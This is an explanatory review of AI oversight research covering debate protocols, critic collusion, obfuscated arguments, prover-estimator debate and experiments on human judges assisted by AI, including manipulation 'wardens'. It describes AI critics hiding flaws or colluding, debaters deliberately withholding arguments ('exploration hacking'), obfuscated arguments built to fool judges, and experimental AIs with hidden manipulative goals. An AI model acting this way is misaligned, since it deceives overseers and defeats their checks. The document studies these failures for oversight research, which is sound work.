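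The critic may also miss the proposer's errors if the two AI systems learned from similar text and similar human ratings, because they may then have the same blind spots. A different kind of model may not share those blind spots, but using one as the critic can make deliberate deception easier. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post he wrote with Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving argues that if a debater can see its opponent's thoughts and the two are similar, the opponent shouldn't be able to hide anything from it. He says this no longer holds if the opponent is much stronger or very different.

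Karnofsky similarly argues that an AI in training may learn to deceive a human auditor more easily than an AI one, because deceiving an AI auditor is more like deceiving a copy of itself.

A similar critic is therefore better for catching deliberate deception, and a different critic for catching honest mistakes. A judge who can use both has good reason to do so, particularly when it is unclear which kind of fault is more likely.

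### Collusion

A critic might also find a fault and not report it. If two AI systems both want something people would not approve of, such as less human oversight, the critic may gain more by letting a bad proposal through than by earning the reward for exposing it. Karnofsky lists this as one of the main ways checks and balances could fail.

Debates between AIs are usually zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seemed honest, but decided that this would make matters worse. Since nobody can define honesty precisely in advance, the two could earn the reward by telling lies that were consistent with each other. A zero-sum game discourages this because a debater that covers for its opponent loses.

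That answer assumes that the debaters try to win. Training encourages this, but it can only reinforce arguments that a debater tries. Buhl and colleagues discuss the possibility that a model deliberately avoids certain good counterarguments so that training can't reinforce them. This is a form of "exploration hacking", and they say nobody yet knows how to rule it out. One partial test is to keep one debater fixed and train the other further. If the fixed debater's reward falls sharply, the other debater had strong arguments that it wasn't using before the extra training.

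Human time is also expensive, so developers may train another model to imitate the human judge and decide most debates. Buhl and colleagues note that this model could collude as well, by misrepresenting what the human judge would have decided.

Using several critics makes collusion harder. Karnofsky gives the example of AI systems that look for security holes. A system with ambitions of its own might hide a hole so it could use it later. But if several systems are rewarded only for finding holes that the others have missed, each has a strong reason to report what it finds first. If ten critics each decided independently and had an 80% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten would do so is only about 11%. Ten copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, though, so Karnofsky wants the systems to be different enough that they can't easily predict one another. Some could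 be deliberately limited models, which are less capable but also less dangerous.

### Critics that sink good ideas

In the invented example, the critic stops the judge from accepting 20 bad proposals but also causes the judge to reject 45 good ones. The critic is therefore worth using only if accepting a bad proposal does more harm than rejecting two or three good ones. That is probably true of designs for a powerful AI, but probably not of ideas for cheap experiments.

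Christiano's rules about rebuttals, serious flaws and ties reduce this problem, but debate has another. Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by refuting a single point, even if its opponent has made several, because this keeps debates short. This rule works well for a mathematical proof, which fails if any step fails. But a case for a new medicine may rest on twenty pieces of evidence and remain strong if one is wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

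A critic might also argue that nobody can know whether a proposal is good. Sometimes this is true, and Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance and can justify it. But debate would be useless if this argument always won. It's easy to notice when debaters claim ignorance too often, but harder to catch the cases where they should have admitted it and didn't.

### Arguments too long to check

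In the debate about prime numbers, Bob could trace Alice's error to a single number because he knew the right count for each half. But Barnes and Christiano found that a debater can often construct an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody had found. Quick tests show it is not prime, so both debaters know it has factors. The dishonest debater nevertheless says it has none, picks a number X, and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of those statements is false, but the honest debater can't say which without a good idea of where the factors are.

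Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because it looks unlike an honest argument. But as far as they could tell, they could construct more convincing versions for all the physics questions they were studying. The debater picks a subclaim that would support the false answer, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and is about 50% likely to be true even though the answer is wrong. It then defends that subclaim with another of the same kind. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has enough false assumptions in place to support almost anything.

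The honest debater can only reply that there is a flaw somewhere and that any given step is probably fine. If one of 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

The judge could reject all long arguments in which every step matters, but would then reject many honest ones. An expert may be right to trust an answer from long experience, yet need a hundred steps to justify it to a layperson. A judge who thinks each step is 99% likely to be right, and treats errors as independent, would give the whole argument only a 37% chance of being sound. A dishonest critic can exploit this by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify some arguments that are too long for a person to check unaided, but only those short or robust enough that a random search would find any flaw that mattered.

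*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a version of debate in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large program, this would mean explaining every piece of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be infeasible even when the AI's own reasoning is quite short.

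### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator.

1. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims that together support it.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
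4. They repeat the process with that subclaim, until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge.

In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates conflict with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they conflict in the other direction. In the last round, Bob's estimate has to match the human's judgement.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks one and says that Bob's figure is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so her average gain is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. If she says it is too high, her average gain is also zero. Hiding a flaw from both debaters therefore no longer helps Alice. To gain on average, she has to know something that Bob's estimates don't reflect.

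In practice, this might look like a code review. Reviewers often can't find the bug in a tangled program but can tell that it probably has one. Under the new rules, Bob can express that suspicion by giving low probabilities to Alice's claims about the code. If the code is good, Alice can answer with many separate tests, which together make a strong case even if Bob doubts each one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice is dishonest, Bob can keep her average reward close to zero without using much more computing power than she does. They also prove that an honest Alice can secure a positive reward whatever Bob does, provided that she can answer her own subclaims correctly and that her argument is stable.

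An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. The researchers measure this with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of the published studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. For an argument that fails if any of its ten subclaims is false, ρ is 10. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.)

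Low stability reduces the reward that an honest Alice can count on, which is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but only 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. Bob's estimates must be precise enough for him to detect such a small reward. In the proof, the computation he needs also grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion, so Alice can use only a few at a time.

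If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it may make the method much less useful. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the theory but said that it doesn't solve the examples from her work with Christiano. She had always seen the difficulty as recognising honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, since a judge could already avoid being fooled by rejecting both. Irving largely agreed. Nobody yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

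It is also unclear whether real AI systems would learn to play the game as the theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), the first attempt to train them to play it, neither side learned much, but the models were small and the study didn't test obfuscated arguments.

Stability matters for the proposal that most worries Christiano's employer, a plan for a safe AI. A plan that works only if all its assumptions are true is unstable, so a prover-estimator debate would tend to reject it even if they were all true. A proposer trained through such debates would have a reason to look for plans with several independent safeguards, which a cautious judge should prefer anyway. But it would need to convince the judge that the safeguards were independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving doubt that people can always tell.

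## Do people judge better with AI help?

AI help often makes people's judgements more accurate, but people with help rarely do much better than the AI would alone. In two recent experiments, people's accuracy in judging factual claims rose by 7 and 16 percentage points after a debate between two AIs. In another, warnings from a second AI more than halved the rate at which people gave in to a manipulative AI. But people who saw an AI's suggestions sometimes caught fewer of its mistakes than people who worked without them.

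A judge who is right 60% of the time alone and 72% with an AI assistant has gained from the help. If the assistant alone is right 80% of the time, the judge would have gained more by copying it. But copying works only as long as the assistant is honest, and people oversee AI systems partly because they can't be sure of that. Interpreting an experiment therefore requires knowing whether it compared assisted people with people working alone or with the AI working alone, and whether any AI in it was trying to mislead them.

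### The first experiments

In early work on this question, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, OpenAI applied the idea to computer code with a model called CriticGPT. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. More thorough AI critics also tend to report more problems that don't exist.

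*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed early results from debate. At first, short debates did not help people answer reading-comprehension questions. Results improved when the debaters could read the whole text and the judge could not. In this setup, Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that people judged better after a debate than after talking to a single adviser who argued for one answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that making the debaters more persuasive helped judges further.

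Making a single adviser more capable had the opposite effect in Khan's experiments. Judges agreed more often with a stronger adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. A single adviser can also obscure the evidence that matters. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), this caused many of the judges' errors in the 2023 study's sessions with human advisers.

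Hiding a text from the judge is a poor way to simulate a capability gap. A judge who can't see the text lacks information, which a debater can supply by quoting it. But someone judging a technical proposal can usually see the whole document and instead lacks the skill or time to assess it. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text, using weak AI models as judges, and found that it no longer reliably beat letting the judge answer directly.

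### Debate about disputed claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were sceptical of those views. Participants first said whether a claim was true. They then spent about 11 minutes questioning either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or one copy that argued for a single side, and answered again. The single copy argued for the wrong answer in about half of its sessions.

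Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views were about 15 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from the adviser. Among sceptics the difference was about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

The adviser's average effect was small because two large, opposite effects mostly cancelled out. Rahman and colleagues' breakdown implies that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the right answer, and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. Accuracy was 70% with debate. If people responded to each argument as they did here, a single adviser would help them more than a debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time (0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 37 ≈ 70). Many AI systems would be right more often than that on ordinary questions. Debate is more useful when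 there is reason to doubt the adviser's honesty, or when the adviser often gets the question wrong.

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the debaters have no hidden evidence and are simply more capable than the judge. They had Claude Opus 4.5 debate ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, and chose participants so that roughly half began with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge a claim about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Each participant read one debate, in which each side made three statements of up to 100 words.

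Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a single adviser. The improvement after debate was larger than chance would usually produce, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only a little above it. The debate group had about 90 people and the other group about 80, so the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

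Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the question for up to ten minutes did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. A company with several judges might therefore do better to collect their votes separately than to hold a meeting.

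The evidence conflicts on whether AI models can replace people as judges of debates. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate after a debate, compared with 70.1% for real people. In the later study, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 79.0% and that of the small model Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer would have to test each model before relying on it as a judge.

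### Can people with help beat the AI alone?

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias*, they found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. The participants may simply have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't, a strategy that stops working once the model knows everything its judges know.

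Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. In the first of two studies, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with GPT-3.5, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%.

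Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the discussion. This did not reliably raise their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on questions the model got wrong. The researchers also looked at 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model gave the wrong one when asked directly. In 40 of them, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. An AI that was good at deception would give people fewer contradictions to find.

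The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. Everyone saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and half also received its list of things to look up. One question asked for the best Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The list's sensible first suggestion was to check the exact meaning of the two verbs that distinguished the answers.

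People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, compared with 75% for GPT-4. After about 16 hours of research per person, both groups were slightly less accurate than if they had accepted every answer unread. Among the first 67 participants, the list made results significantly worse. Experts who reviewed the lists for GPT-4's wrong answers thought each contained at least one question likely to lead towards the truth, but often fewer than half of the six were useful. People may have spent much of their time on checks that could not have exposed the mistake.

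Jain and colleagues had more success by asking people to judge only the cases where the AI was least confident. The task was to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of them correctly, and the majority vote of several people was correct on 80.6%. The researchers ran the fact-checker many times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the fact-checker was correct only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the people's majority vote.

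Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the people search results and relevant quotations raised it to 91.3%, with about 30% fewer errors than the AI made alone. This is some of the best evidence that people can improve on the judgments of an AI that is more accurate than they are. The result depended on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, and on questions that a web search could help answer.

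Later studies tested similar methods on a wider range of tasks and found very little improvement. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. The AI scored 68.9%, and the best combination of human and AI answers scored 69.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right, so it was no help in deciding when to ask a person.

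*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to overseeing AI, such as spotting lies and unsafe plans. The 416 participants and the AI, a version of Claude Sonnet, often got different questions wrong. On 12.7% of nearly 4,000 questions, a panel of three people was right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone. But across 260 ways of setting up that choice, the best available rule scored on average 0.3 percentage points below whichever of the panel or the AI did better alone.

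Those results come from combining answers that people and the AI gave separately. The next table shows results from people who saw the AI's help before they answered.

| Study | Help given | People alone | People with help | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Conversation with the AI | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| Jain and colleagues, cases where the AI was unsure | Search results and quotations | 69.3% | 73.3% | 60.5% |
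| Xu and colleagues, cases where the AI was unsure | The AI's two best answers | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
| Shi and colleagues | The AI's three best answers | 62.5% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | Task split into parts, many already answered | 62.5% | 64.5% | 63.4% |

People with AI help clearly beat the AI alone only in the fact-checking study, where they were already better than it on those sentences. This fits Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, as summarised by Recchia and colleagues. When people were better than the AI at a task, the pair usually did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, as it would be for a judge facing a large capability gap, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone.

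### When the AI has a hidden goal

Comparing an assisted judge with the AI alone makes sense only if the AI is trying to give the right answer. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that were not trying to do this. It tested a protective AI called a warden, which reads a person's conversation with another AI and can send the person private advice. The warden can't block messages or see the other AI's private reasoning.

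In the human study, 120 people each made four decisions while talking with an AI. They chose which candidate to hire, which strategy to present to a company's board, which fund to invest in, and how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of the decisions, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. The manipulator was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was an older, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

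People made the choice the manipulator wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points for three of the decisions, but by only 19 points for hiring, where the drop could be due to chance.

The warden also gave false warnings. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate choice 8.6 points less often. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. Some of the extra caution did little harm. For example, people who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to upload particular files or paste in the relevant text.

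Whether such a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. It would prevent about 35 bad decisions in 100 conversations with manipulators, and spoil about 9 good ones in 100 conversations with honest assistants. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm only when at least a fifth of conversations involve a manipulator. If giving in to a manipulator is ten times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold falls to about 2%. Someone judging ordinary business plans might therefore switch the warden off, but should probably keep it on when judging a plan for a powerful new AI.

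Wachowiak and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations in which AI models took the place of the people. Adding a warden cut the manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but it also cut honest assistants' success rate by 14.8 percentage points. No single model's choices predicted those of the human participants well, so the simulations are more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting how people would behave. A warden no more capable than the model it protected cut the manipulators' success rate to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. A judge's assistant may therefore be useful even if it is much weaker than the proposer.

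In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. For some of them, the chat window labelled manipulative tactics as the AI used them, explained how they worked and named the goal they might serve. These people's beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's goal. But every participant talked to a manipulative AI, so the experiment can't show how often the labels would put people off honest advice.

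The timing of warnings about manipulation seems to matter. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that flattered them, favoured certain brands or used other manipulative techniques. Without warnings, people followed its slanted recommendations 71.7% of the time. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. Briefing people about the techniques beforehand made no significant difference.

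The warnings worked even though people hardly ever reported noticing manipulation. Four in five participants flagged none of the manipulative messages, and those who received timely warnings flagged no more than the others. Participants rarely flagged flattery and excessive agreement, and they followed the AI's recommendations most often when it used these tactics. A judge's sense of not having been manipulated is therefore poor evidence that no manipulation occurred, and a company that asked its judges to report manipulation would miss most of it.

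All three experiments used manipulators that had not been trained against the warning system. A proposer trained against a warden could learn what the warden misses, as it could with any critic. The assistants that gave the warnings were honest. The closest test of a dishonest assistant is the single adviser that argued for the wrong answer about COVID-19 and reduced people's accuracy to 37%. A judge who relies on a warden needs some reason to trust it more than the proposer, such as the warden being an older, weaker model that people have used for longer.

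### Excessive trust and first impressions

Giving judges the answer can discourage them from looking for mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues tested this by showing different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output, using only sentences for which its confidence was low.

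When the fact-checker was right, people who saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, seeing its reasoning and verdict made people significantly less accurate than those without help. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. People who saw only the search results and quotations gained less when the fact-checker was right (79.3%), but lost nothing when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). The search results and quotations were often useful even when the fact-checker was wrong.

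In this study, showing people two opposing cases, as in a very short debate, also kept them from trusting the fact-checker too much. But it didn't help them when the fact-checker was right, and they may have ignored the two cases. Participants in the COVID-19 study gained more from debate, perhaps because they could question both sides over three rounds.

In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, assistance barely changed overall accuracy but greatly reduced how many of the AI's errors people caught. On questions Claude Sonnet got wrong, panels without help were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for panels that saw its three best answers. On questions it got right, this help raised accuracy by 7.3 points. Splitting tasks into parts with Gemini's help had a similar effect. People correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% and 84.9% with the two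 kinds of help.

These comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the drop. Still, a judge is there largely to catch the AI's errors, and overall accuracy would not have shown most of this loss.

People also tend to anchor on the first answer an AI suggests. Xu and colleagues showed participants the AI's two best answers, each with an explanation, and found that participants gave too little weight to the second even when it was correct. The help raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance.

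Hiding which answer was the AI's top choice didn't help much when Shi and colleagues tried it. They listed three answers in random order and left out the AI's confidence in each. In a test of spotting lies, when the AI's top choice was wrong and another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Because the order was random, it can't explain this result. The AI's top choice was probably also the answer that looked most plausible to people.

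Asking people to work on parts of a problem seems to preserve more of their own judgement, if the parts are the right ones. In the study by Xu and colleagues, this method didn't help more on questions that the AI had got right, and it raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts. It didn't improve accuracy at detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. When Shi and colleagues tried a similar method, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts in one set of questions, so people were mostly reviewing its answers again.

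Another common suggestion is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Earlier research on simpler decisions found that this reduces excessive trust. But participants in the studies of COVID-19 claims and of law, medicine and Lojban gave their own answers first, and many still accepted the AI's wrong answers. A first answer only helps if the person has some basis for it, and people answering questions on Lojban were close to guessing. Making people stop and write a response to each warning didn't clearly help either. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who had to do this followed the AI's slanted recommendations 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate without warnings.

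The right amount of help also changes as judges gain experience. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people after practice, the judges' accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer improved their judgement of the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made it worse. Combining human and AI verdicts still beat the AI alone, at 90.3%. A company that tests an assistant on new staff could therefore give its experienced judges help that makes them less accurate.

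### Confidence without accuracy

More work can make a judge more confident without making them more accurate. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their own research, even when the answers were wrong. Someone who already believes an answer may look for support and find it, which is the confirmation bias named in the paper's title. A company might take 20 minutes of independent research as a sign of careful review, even though that research can strengthen a mistaken belief.

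A single adviser can have the same effect. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong about a COVID-19 claim both before and after the session, confidence rose about twice as much with a single adviser as with a debate. Rahman and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing from a single adviser, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

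Hearing both sides doesn't always improve confidence this way. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people who had read arguments for both answers had worse Brier scores than people who hadn't. The model was right three-quarters of the time, so people who trusted it confidently usually scored well. The same trust in a model that was usually wrong would have led to poor scores.

Confidence can still help a company decide which verdicts to act on. Carro and colleagues found that 61.3% of verdicts after a debate were correct. When people reported at least 85% confidence, 75.0% of their verdicts were correct, but only 27.6% of all verdicts were that confident. A company that accepted proposals only on such verdicts would have to reject or re-examine most proposals, and a quarter of its confident verdicts would still be wrong.

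## Can people and AI together judge AI-generated research?

Some AI developers want AI systems to work out how to make later, more powerful systems safe. This plan combines the two ideas above, since the AI doing the research would have roughly human ability and the people judging its work would have AI help. It depends on those people being able to tell good research from research that only looks good. But experienced safety researchers agree with one another about research proposals little more often than chance would predict, and most AI models do no better than chance at predicting which proposals those researchers prefer. Research is much easier to judge when an experiment or a computer program can check it.

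### Good enough to help

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, set out the plan in a 2022 post called *alignment mvp*. MVP stands for "minimal viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product worth having. Leike's MVP is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. People may be unable to solve the whole alignment problem alone, but they would only have to build this first system, which could help with the rest.

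Leike argued that the system need not be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things at once. Like Karnofsky, he worried that it might speed up AI development more than alignment research, since much of the daily work is the same in both.

In 2023, OpenAI announced a team to carry out the plan. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Daniel Filan asked Leike what "human-level" would mean. Leike expected the system to be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He wanted to compare how useful it was for alignment research with how good it was at dangerous things, such as telling coherent lies or persuading an engineer to copy it off the company's computers. The goal was a system that people could trust with the work, even if OpenAI could have built a more capable one. He said OpenAI could hold the system back because it would not have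 to compete in a market.

Filan objected that an AI able to make new discoveries about misalignment would have to be creative and good at planning, and might therefore already be dangerous. Leike replied that nobody knows in which order AI systems will acquire these skills, and that only experiments can settle it. So far the order looks unfavourable, because models have overtaken people at changing opinions in text conversations, but most still can't judge safety proposals the way experienced researchers do.

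Leike also proposed giving the system small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting experiments to follow a finished paper. A person would reward suggestions that looked promising, without waiting years to see where they led. This resembles the training that Farquhar and colleagues later tested, and it is likewise vulnerable to a single persuasive suggestion.

### Is judging easier than inventing?

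The plan relies on the claim that evaluating ideas is easier than generating them. Leike wrote that he finds it much easier to see whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, also from 2022, he called this a very general principle that holds for alignment research too. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he acknowledged exceptions, such as that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. He maintained that the principle holds for academic research.

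His 2022 post asks what the best of a million ideas from a future language model would look like. In the online discussion, a critic replied that this kind of selection is the main problem, because a search for strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. The critic added that people can judge work in mathematics and physics because those fields have precise formulations of what researchers are looking for, which alignment research lacks.

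Another reader illustrated the worry with invented numbers. In this example, 2^200 possible documents would look to a reviewer like promising alignment proposals, but only 2^100 of them are correct. A system that picked promising documents at random would find a correct one once in 2^100 tries, and choosing the most impressive ones would not improve the odds.

A defender of evaluation pointed out that the same arithmetic applies to people. Most persuasive documents a person could write are also wrong, yet human researchers write good ones. The critic replied that researchers can examine their own thinking and so have reason to trust it. An AI may think so differently from people that faking a readable line of reasoning would be easier for it than following one.

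The defender also thought that the time available for judging matters a great deal. Fooling the judge is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. If it is long and well-informed critics point out flaws, good work soon becomes the easier way to pass, though this depends on the kind of work.

Leike added that if people can't recognise a good proposal, they will also struggle to adopt one written by a human. Another participant feared instead that people would be too easily convinced, because informal arguments often hide flaws. This participant guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise good encryption. Even if judging a finished design is quick, learning how to judge may take most of the effort.

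In the same discussion, Leike conceded that people on their own probably can't avoid accepting bad proposals, though he thought they might manage it with the first systems able to do useful alignment research. He was more optimistic that people with AI help would be better at judging proposals than at producing them. He also said that accepting bad proposals is much worse than missing good ones, because more computing power can make up for missed ideas.

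Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are good, and a judge accepts 2 of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. The judge then accepts about 10 bad proposals, so only one in six accepted proposals is good. Generating ten times as many proposals would produce more good ones but leave that share unchanged. If the judge instead accepted only 0.1% of the bad ones, two-thirds of the accepted proposals would be good.

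### How often do reviewers agree?

It can take years to find out whether a research idea was good, so studies often measure whether judges agree instead. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models could predict which safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals answering 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

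Before discussion, a researcher preferred the same one of two proposals as a researcher from the other pair 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. But it seems to have made the researchers' confidence more informative. When they reported strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after it. It reached 83% when they had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart, though only 19 comparisons met that standard.

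For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. The best of the 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and the other 18 models' results were consistent with guessing. Fable 5 beat chance only narrowly, but its agreement rose from 48% to 60% when it had more computation for reasoning. Developers have since released stronger models.

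Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model assigned to its preferred one by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 comparisons between proposals that answered the same question. A proposer could exploit this by sticking closely to the question, even if the research wasn't worth doing.

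The 77% for human researchers overstates how well they judge research, because the benchmark leaves out most of the comparisons they disagreed on, which a company choosing what to work on would still have to make. The benchmark also records researchers' preferences rather than how the research turned out, so even a model that scored 100% might just be repeating their mistakes.

AI reviewers may also favour work by other AI systems. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues collected one-page plans for eight research projects. For each project, a researcher who had worked on the topic wrote one plan, and mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek wrote one each. Four of the study's authors, all faculty members or senior postdocs, scored the 32 plans without knowing who had written them. So did two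 newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5.

The human reviewers gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. Both AI reviewers scored the AI plans about one point higher than the human ones. They also correctly identified whether a human or an AI wrote each of the 32 plans, while the human reviewers recognised 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones.

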